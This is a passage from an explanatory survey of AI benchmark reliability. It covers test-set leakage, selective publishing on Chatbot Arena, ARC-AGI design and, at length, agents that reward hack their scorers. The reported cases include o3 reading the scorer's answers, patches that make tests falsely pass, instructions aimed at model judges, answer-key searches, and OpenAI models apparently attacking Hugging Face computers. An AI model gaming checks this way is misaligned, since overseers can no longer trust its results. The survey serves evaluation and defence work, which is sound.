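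Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, although the relationship was loose. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

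A small drop in score on new problems doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. More likely, Mistral Large was also trained on the old problems but was good enough at arithmetic to solve new ones.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models. These are language models that have not yet been trained as assistants and continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions of the test in their original order, with the correct answers. It also reproduced a typing error,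 "examble", from one programming test.

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it together with the official answer. By this standard, ERNIE had leaked 96% of the programming test HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA's main set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base had leaked 9%, 0.8% and none. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks and counted every leaked question as wrong:

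| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is too harsh a measure of the model's ability because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the problems counted as not leaked, so the model solved roughly 86% of those. ERNIE may also have seen some of them without reciting them. Questions certainly leaked, but it is unclear how many points this added to ERNIE's score.

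Newer agents may also have learned the hidden tests that check their work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, as if they had been in its instructions. The previous version never did this. When the auditors changed a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. In a repeat of the audit, Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions for a piece of four-part choral music. It included the range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each voice, although the instructions gave no ranges. A musician might have guessed similar ranges, so Kimi K3.1's continued use of outdated rules is stronger evidence that the models had learned the tests.

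In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) deliberately leaked answers to measure how much this raises a model's score. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in and nothing to show which is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. He then trained two versions of the same model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the other half. This let him test every task on one version that had seen its answer and one that hadn't.

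Without the answers, the models scored about 25%, as expected. Training on the answers raised their scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and changing the names and structure of the data left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. So a designer can't fix a leaked benchmark just by rephrasing the questions. But the gains are small given that the training repeated each piece of information 32 times. Exposure to an answer doesn't guarantee that a model will remember it, and these arbitrary answers may be harder to remember than those of a real exam.

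### Publishing only the best result

A leaderboard can mislead even if no question leaks, because companies choose which results to publish. Chatbot arenas rank models by visitors' votes. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined the best-known of these sites, Chatbot Arena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), they found that OpenAI, Meta and Google could get more data from the arena than others and test several variants of a model, which let them game the rankings. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

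Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. If luck typically moves a model's measured rating up or down by 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer who tries a benchmark with many settings and reports only the best run inflates their score in the same way.

The arena's operators replied that any company could submit more variants, so those that submitted fewer were not being treated unfairly. Equal access answers the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't make the highest of many ratings accurate. New votes after the release will remove the part of the rating that was due to luck, but not an advantage that a company gained by using the arena's data to learn what its voters like.

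### Secret, fresh and generated questions

The simplest defence against leaks is a private test set, which the designers withhold from developers and the public. But a commercial model runs on its company's own computers, so testing it means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought companies would probably not train on the questions, but held back a few extra problems in case one did. ARC Prize keeps a fully private set for its competition and uses a separate, semi-private set for commercial models. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions.

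Other designers replace the questions regularly. LiveBench uses recent material, and LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems. A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. But somebody has to keep writing them, and if this month's questions are harder than last month's, a new model may look worse than an old one that is no better. Zhang and colleagues needed three rounds of review and several experiments to match the difficulty of one set of school problems.

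A program can produce new versions of a question much more cheaply. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the program changes this to 5-page letters and 3 friends, the answer becomes 1,560. A model that has memorised "624" will fail the new version, but one that has memorised the method for this problem will still succeed. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the problems one could ask.

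Larger changes to a benchmark can reveal more, but the results are harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test in which researchers changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have learned the original tasks too well, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. A comparison with people or with older models, like the one for GSM1k, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

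Designers can also make leaks easier to detect. They can put a unique string of characters in every file of a benchmark, so that developers can find copies in their training data and delete them. This works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the string. Designers can also write questions with several acceptable answers and put only one of them, chosen at random, in the answer key. If each of 200 questions has two equally good answers, even a perfect solver will match the key only about half the time, so a system that matches it 80% of the time has almost certainly had access to the key. However, this method lowers the scores of systems that haven't seen the key and makes those scores depend more on luck.

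### ARC-AGI and the lookalike puzzles

The first two versions of ARC-AGI protected strongly against memorising, because every puzzle had its own rule and official scores came from puzzles that developers had never seen. But the hidden puzzles were similar in kind to the public ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers could exploit this. They ask a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Then they repeat the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble one that the model has practised.

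Nothing has leaked in this case, and the model has never seen the hidden answers. But the puzzles are no longer new to it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's evidence that this has happened comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation sent the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. It could not have worked this out from the grids, so its training data must have contained material about the benchmark. However, it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019, or from discussions about them. The colours don't show that Google trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, or that the material raised its score.

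For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Most of the rules in the private games don't appear in the public ones, so practising on the public set should help much less. The foundation also keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves.

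The program-length check is meant to keep the hidden games different from each other. Two games that each need a 300-line program fail the check if a single program of 300 lines or fewer can play both. Passing the check doesn't prove that two games are different, since there may be a short program that plays both but that nobody has thought of.

The limit on random play, one success in 10,000 tries, guards against luck. If the player has five keys, a level that requires six particular presses in a row meets the limit, because random pressing would succeed once in 15,625 tries, but a level that requires only five presses would be solved too often, once in 3,125 tries. Real levels usually have many solutions, so the foundation uses a program to map the situations a player can reach and the moves between them, and estimates the odds from this map. It also runs random players for up to a million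 moves to check that they never complete any level after the first. The introductory levels can be easier. In the public game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 tries.

These measures make memorising and guessing nearly useless, but they can't stop a company from inventing its own games in the same format and training on them. The foundation says its official leaderboard will discount gains from such training "to the extent possible", but it usually can't see what a company trained on. Every official test of a commercial model also sends the 55 semi-private games to its developer's computers. Testing the model on the fully private games would be the obvious way to check for leaks, but it would expose those games in the same way.

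## Agents that exploit the scoring system

An agent needs to run programs, edit files and browse the web to complete its tasks, whereas a language model taking a written exam can only return text. This access may also let the agent find the answers or alter the program that marks its work. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task.

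METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a typical case. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program looked inside the running scorer for that answer and returned it instead of computing it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

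### What can be exploited

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how vulnerable popular benchmarks are. They built BenchJack, an auditing tool that guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works, including every point where the scorer reads something the tested system could influence. It then searches for known types of flaw, and finally builds an exploit and keeps improving it. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way, without altering it beforehand, and may use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

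BenchJack attacked ten agent benchmarks, which cover programming, data science, websites, desktop software and computer networks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%, because the tasks differ widely and no single exploit worked on all of them.

In total, BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Wang and colleagues sort them into eight classes, which they had derived from earlier incidents:

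| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Where the main exploit used it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring. | SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers, either on its own computer or on the web. | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
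| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text that the agent wrote, which can give the agent control over the scorer. | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Unprotected model judge | The agent's answer goes into the judge's prompt without safeguards, so the judge may follow instructions hidden in it. | – |
| Weak string matching | The scorer only looks for certain words or numbers, so an answer that lists many possibilities can pass. | WebArena |
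| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring program gives credit in some cases without checking the work. | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on test results or logs that the agent could have changed. | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as full control of its computer. | – |

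The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how exploitable it is, because most flaws affect either one task or every task. One flaw that affects every task may matter more than a hundred that each affect one. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws easier to exploit.

A single flaw in how SWE-bench Verified is scored can affect the whole benchmark. The model submits a patch, a set of changes to a project's files. The scorer applies the patch in a container (an isolated workspace), restores the official test files in case the model has altered them, runs the tests and reads the results. But it leaves in place any other files that the patch adds, and some kinds of file can change how the testing software reports its results. A patch that fixes nothing can therefore make every test appear to pass. Even excellent tests don't prevent this,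 because the scorer relies on a report produced in an environment that the model could change.

BenchJack's scores are close to a worst case because it can study a benchmark's scoring code at length before attacking. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) gave leading models only the task description and found that the models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five command-line benchmarks.

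### What models do exploit

BenchJack was designed to look for exploits. A model attempting a task may never find a scoring flaw, or may find one and still attempt the task without exploiting it. Researchers have to examine ordinary runs to find out how often models cheat.

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR thinks the most likely reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. Wang and colleagues cite METR when they claim that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat in over 30% of evaluation runs, but METR's figures support this only for o3 on RE-Bench.

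Misunderstanding can't explain all of these cases. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. Instructions did little to help. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, according to METR's results as reproduced in Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. When the prompt asked for methods that the designer had probably intended, the figure was 95%, though with so few runs the difference may be due to chance. METR's human testers could earn more money with a higher score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. (A few had used simpler methods, such as starting their clock late.)

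Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate a "time horizon" for GPT-5.6 Sol: the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR got three very different estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
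|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The first, its standard method, counts every run in which the model cheats as a failure. This may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

### Looking up the fix

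Benchmarks built from old software bugs are especially easy to cheat on because the bugs have already been fixed, and the fixes may be on the web or in the project's commit history, the record of its changes. Wang and colleagues cite a GitHub report that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose reported SWE-bench score was 81.4%, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, though it might have solved some of those problems without copying.

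Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested how much such copying affects scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the commit history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

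Copied fixes accounted for about 55 of the model's original 87 points, but closing these sources lowered its score by only 14. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another run, in which a leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. Copying is therefore a strong sign that a score is unreliable, but it only weakly suggests that the model lacks the ability to solve the tasks.

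The amount of copying also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under Cursor's restrictions, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points. Jain concludes that newer models cheat much more, but notes that OpenAI's models don't show the same trend. Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, also found mixed results on other benchmarks, including one on which more capable models cheated less.

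### Tests that measure cheating

Other researchers build tasks to test whether models will take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Each job had an honest solution, but the environment also offered ways to avoid the work. Finding certain entries in a large log, for example, took about eight steps. In one run, o3 found a file of answers meant for the scorer and copied them in two steps.

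Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, cheated only 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, even when it succeeds by cheating. This may explain the gap, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

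Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve legitimately but left the shortcuts unchanged, and all 13 models cheated more often. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8%. Sonnet's increase alone could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models. A model's good behaviour on easy tasks is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave on hard ones, which matters because benchmark designers keep making their tasks harder.

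Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task and planted a shortcut in each. The shortcut raised the score on a public test set but was useless on a second, hidden test set.

In one task, each data point comes from a particular source, such as a device, and the value to predict is

predictable part + source's own offset + noise.

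Suppose a device's features predict a reading of 10, but the device always reads about 4 too high. A model that uses the features as intended predicts 10 and is off by about 4. An agent can score better by averaging the device's earlier readings, which gives about 14. This works on the public test set because that set contains the same devices as the training data. The hidden test set contains only new devices, so there are no earlier readings to average.

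Two AI judges reviewed the runs, and on average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against such shortcuts, but the warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, with a drop of 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the warning than without it.

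The 57.1% figure comes from tasks that Prasad and colleagues made sure had a tempting shortcut. Real tasks may not have one, so the figure doesn't mean that agents cheat on more than half of ordinary tasks. In a pilot that used an existing research project, agents worked on improving the training of a small language model. The researchers saw no clear cheating, even when they put the agents under pressure. In another pilot, they removed four rules against cheating from the instructions, and Claude cheated in four out of five runs. Both pilots were small, but they suggest that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the set-up.

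The definition of cheating is also broad. The judges were instructed to count a solution as reward hacking if it did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one, even if the agent had got there through "ordinary optimization". Averaging a device's earlier readings is good statistics if the same devices will appear again, and the agent's main instruction was to get the best public score. The 54.0% is harder to excuse, because the prompt in those runs explicitly warned against this shortcut. But all of the evidence comes from three kinds of artificial task, and the rate ranged from 82.5% on the device task to 16.3% on one with random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

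### Closing the gaps

Designers can prevent much of this cheating without making a benchmark harder for systems that don't cheat. Thaman tested several changes together, including protected scoring files, stricter checks on each step and less access to files. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that models completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

The most important fix is to separate the scorer from the agent. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its scorer in the environment the agent had just used, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result. The new version applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. This discards changes outside the patch but can't detect a trick inside it, like the one in SWE-bench Verified. The scorer also has to remove or restore any submitted file that could affect the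 tests.

Designers also have to keep agents from finding the answers. Removing the reference solution from the agent's computer isn't enough if the agent can find it online. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web research benchmark it was taking, then searched for the answer key. It found and decoded the answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others. The maintainers of SWE-bench have removed later commits from the project copies that agents receive. Dan and colleagues go further by blocking all network access except the connection to the model.

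Limiting permissions reduces the damage an agent can do if another safeguard fails. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents not have full administrator rights by default, and that they be able to write only to the folders they need and reach only the websites a task requires. The damage may extend beyond the benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI models, apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and benchmarks, and those of several other victims.

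Model judges need their own protection because an agent can write an answer that addresses the judge instead of the question. The judge may treat a line such as "this answer meets all the criteria" as part of its instructions. Designers can mark where the answer begins and ends, remove text that looks like an instruction, and have the judge check specific claims and reply in a fixed format. Where possible, an ordinary program should also check the verdict. Wang and colleagues rated flaws of this type as less severe than most because whether a trick works depends on the judge model.

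A designer can look for all these problems before releasing a benchmark. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 items, one of which is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores above zero. This check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench that rewarded such an agent. Saxena and colleagues automate the search with three AI agents. The first tries to pass without doing the task, and the second repairs the scorer. The third checks that a legitimate solution still passes, because the second could otherwise stop all cheating by making the scorer reject everything.

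### Reading the transcripts

After a test, evaluators can read the record of what the agent did, which can reveal an exploit that nobody expected. The record is usually too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use a model to select suspicious runs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in programming, found that a model judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and that additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

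Less obvious exploits are easy to miss. METR checked the same set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by asking another model to read the transcripts. Together the two methods found five real cases. The score check missed two of them, the transcript review missed one, and both may have missed others. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning explained the exploit in 72% of cases, so a monitor that looks only for such explanations would miss the rest.

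METR also warns developers against simply training a model not to do whatever a monitor catches, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. METR thinks it is safer to use the monitor to find flaws in the scorer and then fix them.

### How far repairs have worked

Wang and colleagues tested whether AI can fix the flaws it finds. After BenchJack attacked each benchmark, a second agent patched the benchmark and BenchJack attacked it again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. After one round, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks.

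The researchers continued with those four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each remained exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any on WebArena or OSWorld. Another attacker might still exploit those two, because the researchers used BenchJack both to guide the repairs and to test the results.

Patching did not work on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the problem was in the basic design. If the agent and the scorer share a process or environment, a patch can block one way of interfering with the scorer, but the agent still has access to it and can try another. The designers have to move the scorer out of the agent's reach, which means rebuilding part of the benchmark.

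Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 on 6 May, the same month as the BenchJack study, with fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks. Some of the changes make individual tasks harder to cheat on, but fixing tasks one by one can't remove a weakness that affects all of them. Separately, the Terminal-Bench team began to require transcripts of all successful runs submitted to its leaderboard. An AI judge reads the transcripts, and a run with reward hacking scores zero.

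The team treats cheating by the people who submit an agent as a separate offence. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it said was an accident. The team removed both agents from the leaderboard. Better model behaviour would not prevent this kind of cheating, because people supplied the answers.

SWE-Bench Pro has had the most thorough repair. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a version with 642 of the original 731 tasks that scores solutions in a fresh environment and restricts network access. They discarded tasks with faulty tests and corrected many of the remaining instructions and grading scripts, which made the benchmark fairer and probably easier. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in this version. The network restrictions prevented it from looking up the fixes online during the test,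 but it may have remembered some from its training.

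## How the requirements conflict

The repaired SWE-Bench Pro is harder to cheat on, but it no longer provides much information about the best models. Designers often face trade-offs like this, because a change that helps with one of the four requirements can make another harder to meet.

### Five conflicts

If tasks have to be easy for people and hard for machines, each new model leaves fewer to choose from. ARC-AGI's designers kept finding such tasks partly by making them longer. Some of the remaining tasks involve vision. In a test that Epoch AI described in May 2026, its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked which step first uses each part. Leading models scored around 40%, while people seem to need well under half an hour to do the task.

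Cheap scoring conflicts with realism. The Remote Labor Index, for example, takes real projects from freelancing websites and has people compare the AI's work with a human's. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A program could add up the café's profit, but profit also depends on the rent and the weather, and a month of business yields only one result. Epoch AI expects more tests like this, though perhaps as repeated case studies rather than benchmarks.

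Cheap scoring also makes gaming easier, because a program applies a fixed rule that developers can optimize for. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of Chatbot Arena. Its formula for turning votes into a ranking is public and doesn't change, so a developer can train a model to win votes there without making it better in general.

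One remedy from economics is to keep developers uncertain about the scoring rule. Suppose a developer can raise a model's coding score by 10 points, its writing score by 10, or both by 5. If coding counts for 80% of the total, working only on coding adds 8 points. If the designer will instead toss a coin to decide which skill counts for 80%, working only on coding adds either 8 points or 2, while working on both always adds 5. The average is the same, so a developer who dislikes risk will improve both skills, but the ranking now depends partly on a coin toss.

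Secrecy keeps questions from leaking but also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, is almost entirely private, so outsiders could inspect only a few sample problems. FutureHouse, by contrast, was able to check the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI had been publishing model scores on a faulty version of FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

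OpenAI was an exception, because it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of OpenAI's 28 problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. If OpenAI had trained the model on its share, one would expect the opposite, although the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

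The last conflict is between having many tasks and making each one carefully. With 2,500 questions, Humanity's Last Exam has a sampling error of only about one percentage point for a model that scores 60%, but experts dispute about 15% of its public answer key. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct wrong answers. GPQA has far fewer questions, and several specialists worked on each. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says this effort is part of why GPQA took roughly two years to saturate.

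### Public and private benchmarks

Truong and colleagues try to resolve the conflict over secrecy by dividing a benchmark into two parts. Its *content* consists of the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule. Its *design* consists of the ability it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare five tests that handle these parts differently:

| Test | What is private | What this protects | What remains hidden or at risk |
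|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission test | Current questions | Pupils can't learn the answers beforehand | The public can't check the current questions |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, a US government institute | The test photographs, often even afterwards | Companies can't tune their software to them | Outsiders know little about the specific tasks |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | The test sets | Developers can't train on them | Researchers can't verify results, and Scale AI also sells training data |
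| Chatbot Arena | New prompts, until visitors type them | Models can't memorise the questions | Companies know the ranking formula and can publish only their best results |
| HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford | Almost nothing | Anyone can repeat the evaluation | Models may have trained on the questions |

One recommendation is to keep a benchmark's content private and change it regularly, but make its design fully public. This follows the example of the SAT, whose organisers keep the questions secret but publish studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than school exams, because a pupil remembers only a few questions, while a company that runs its own model on the benchmark receives them all.

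This division is sensible, but it wouldn't have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, which were in the content. The proposal is also unclear about scoring, because Truong and colleagues want to hide the rule that combines results into a ranking but list scoring methods among the things that designers should publish. If the rule stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether an unexpected ranking reflects the models or a mistake. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) similarly objects that a private benchmark leaves its curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that secrecy also doesn't stop companies from testing many versions and publishing the best.

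Hardware could keep private test questions from the developers whose models are being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes sending the model and the questions over encrypted connections to a protected part of a computer, where neither side can read the other's material. It puts the extra computation at less than 5%. This method could keep ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks from developers during official tests. But developers would have to let their models leave their own computers, and outsiders still couldn't check the questions.

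GSM1k and other unpublished copies of public tests show how much public exposure inflates scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls such a copy a private mirror. It describes an experiment in which researchers wrote counterparts to the questions in another public benchmark and confirmed their similarity with four statistical checks. Some of the 20 models they tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. But to make a mirror, designers have to repeat most of the work of building the benchmark.

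*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses simulations to compare different levels of benchmark secrecy. Scores overstated what simulated consumers experienced more often when all the benchmarks were public than at any other level of secrecy. This supports private testing, although the result depends on assumptions about how companies and consumers behave.

### Giving up part of the old recipe

In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI argued that a familiar recipe for reasoning benchmarks had become obsolete: text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts no more than several hours, and are still done better by human experts than by AI. Designers now have to give up at least one of these four elements. Epoch AI expected this to require more time and money but to leave plenty of room for new benchmarks.

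Results since then support the claim that the recipe is obsolete. FrontierMath's hardest tier largely follows it, with text-only problems whose answers a program can check, though the hardest take experts days. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the original version, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September, after the corrections. Whether dropping one element leaves enough room is less certain:

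| Element dropped | Example | Main cost | Results since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | ARC-AGI-3 and other games | Designers have to build images or games | The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from below 1% to 100% |
| Short tasks | MirrorCode, EBR-bench | Long runs and uncertain human baselines | Models showed little or no learning on EBR-bench by August |
| Easy grading | Remote Labor Index, Andon Café | People have to judge the work, or a case study replaces the score | Epoch AI named both in August as examples of messier, more realistic tests |
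| Experts beat AI | FrontierMath Erdős | Nobody knows how many problems can be solved | GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in September, and OpenAI's proofs solved many more in October |

ARC-AGI-3 is a weak test of the first option. Epoch AI said only that it "arguably" fits. The official harness also passes the screen to the model as characters, so a high score doesn't show that the model has good visual perception. But the benchmark saturated quickly, so an unfamiliar format may not protect a benchmark for long.

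In MirrorCode, a model receives a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. Designers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program, from ten lines of code to millions, but models had solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Tom Adamczewski, who developed it, thought one solved task might take an engineer several weeks, but called this estimate "extremely speculative". Measuring how long people take would be slow and expensive, so benchmarks with very long tasks may also lack a human baseline.

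EBR-bench may last longer because it tests learning. A model plays the same long strategy board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI checks whether it improves. Models played reasonably well from the start but gained little, if anything, from practice. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed.

Unsolved problems can also quickly become unusable. Epoch AI notes that proofs OpenAI released in October solved many of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI plans to compare models only on the problems that were still open when the models' training data ended, but that set will shrink as people or machines solve more problems.

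Burnham doesn't regard saturation as a failure, because even a benchmark that models solve on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. He recommends releasing a few sample tasks early and changing course if models solve them. This saves money, but it selects tasks that current models fail, which introduces bias.

Epoch AI's recipe leaves out resistance to gaming. Dropping one of the recipe's elements can make gaming worse, since long tasks with many tools give agents more opportunities to cheat.

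### What the four requirements leave out

A benchmark can meet all four requirements and still be hard to use or interpret. To work out what else matters, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (*BetterBench*, 2024) reviewed the literature and interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They chose 46 criteria and scored 24 benchmarks on each, giving 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for only acknowledging it and none for ignoring it.

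Few of Reuel and colleagues' 46 criteria correspond to the four requirements. A benchmark gets points for reporting human performance, validating its automatic scoring and guarding against models being accidentally trained on its questions, but not for being hard for machines. Reuel and colleagues discuss gaming separately, partly because gaming is hard for an outsider to assess. Most of the criteria concern matters such as whether the designers explain what the benchmark measures, document its limitations, provide working code and name someone to contact.

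Of the 24 benchmarks, 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results. MMLU, one of the most widely used, had the lowest overall score, at 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA scored 11. Companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

Repeated runs matter because you can't tell from a single run whether a model solves a problem reliably or solved it by luck. Epoch AI made additional attempts at FrontierMath Erdős with GPT-6 Astra, varying the budget and agent setup. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, but another in only two of four.

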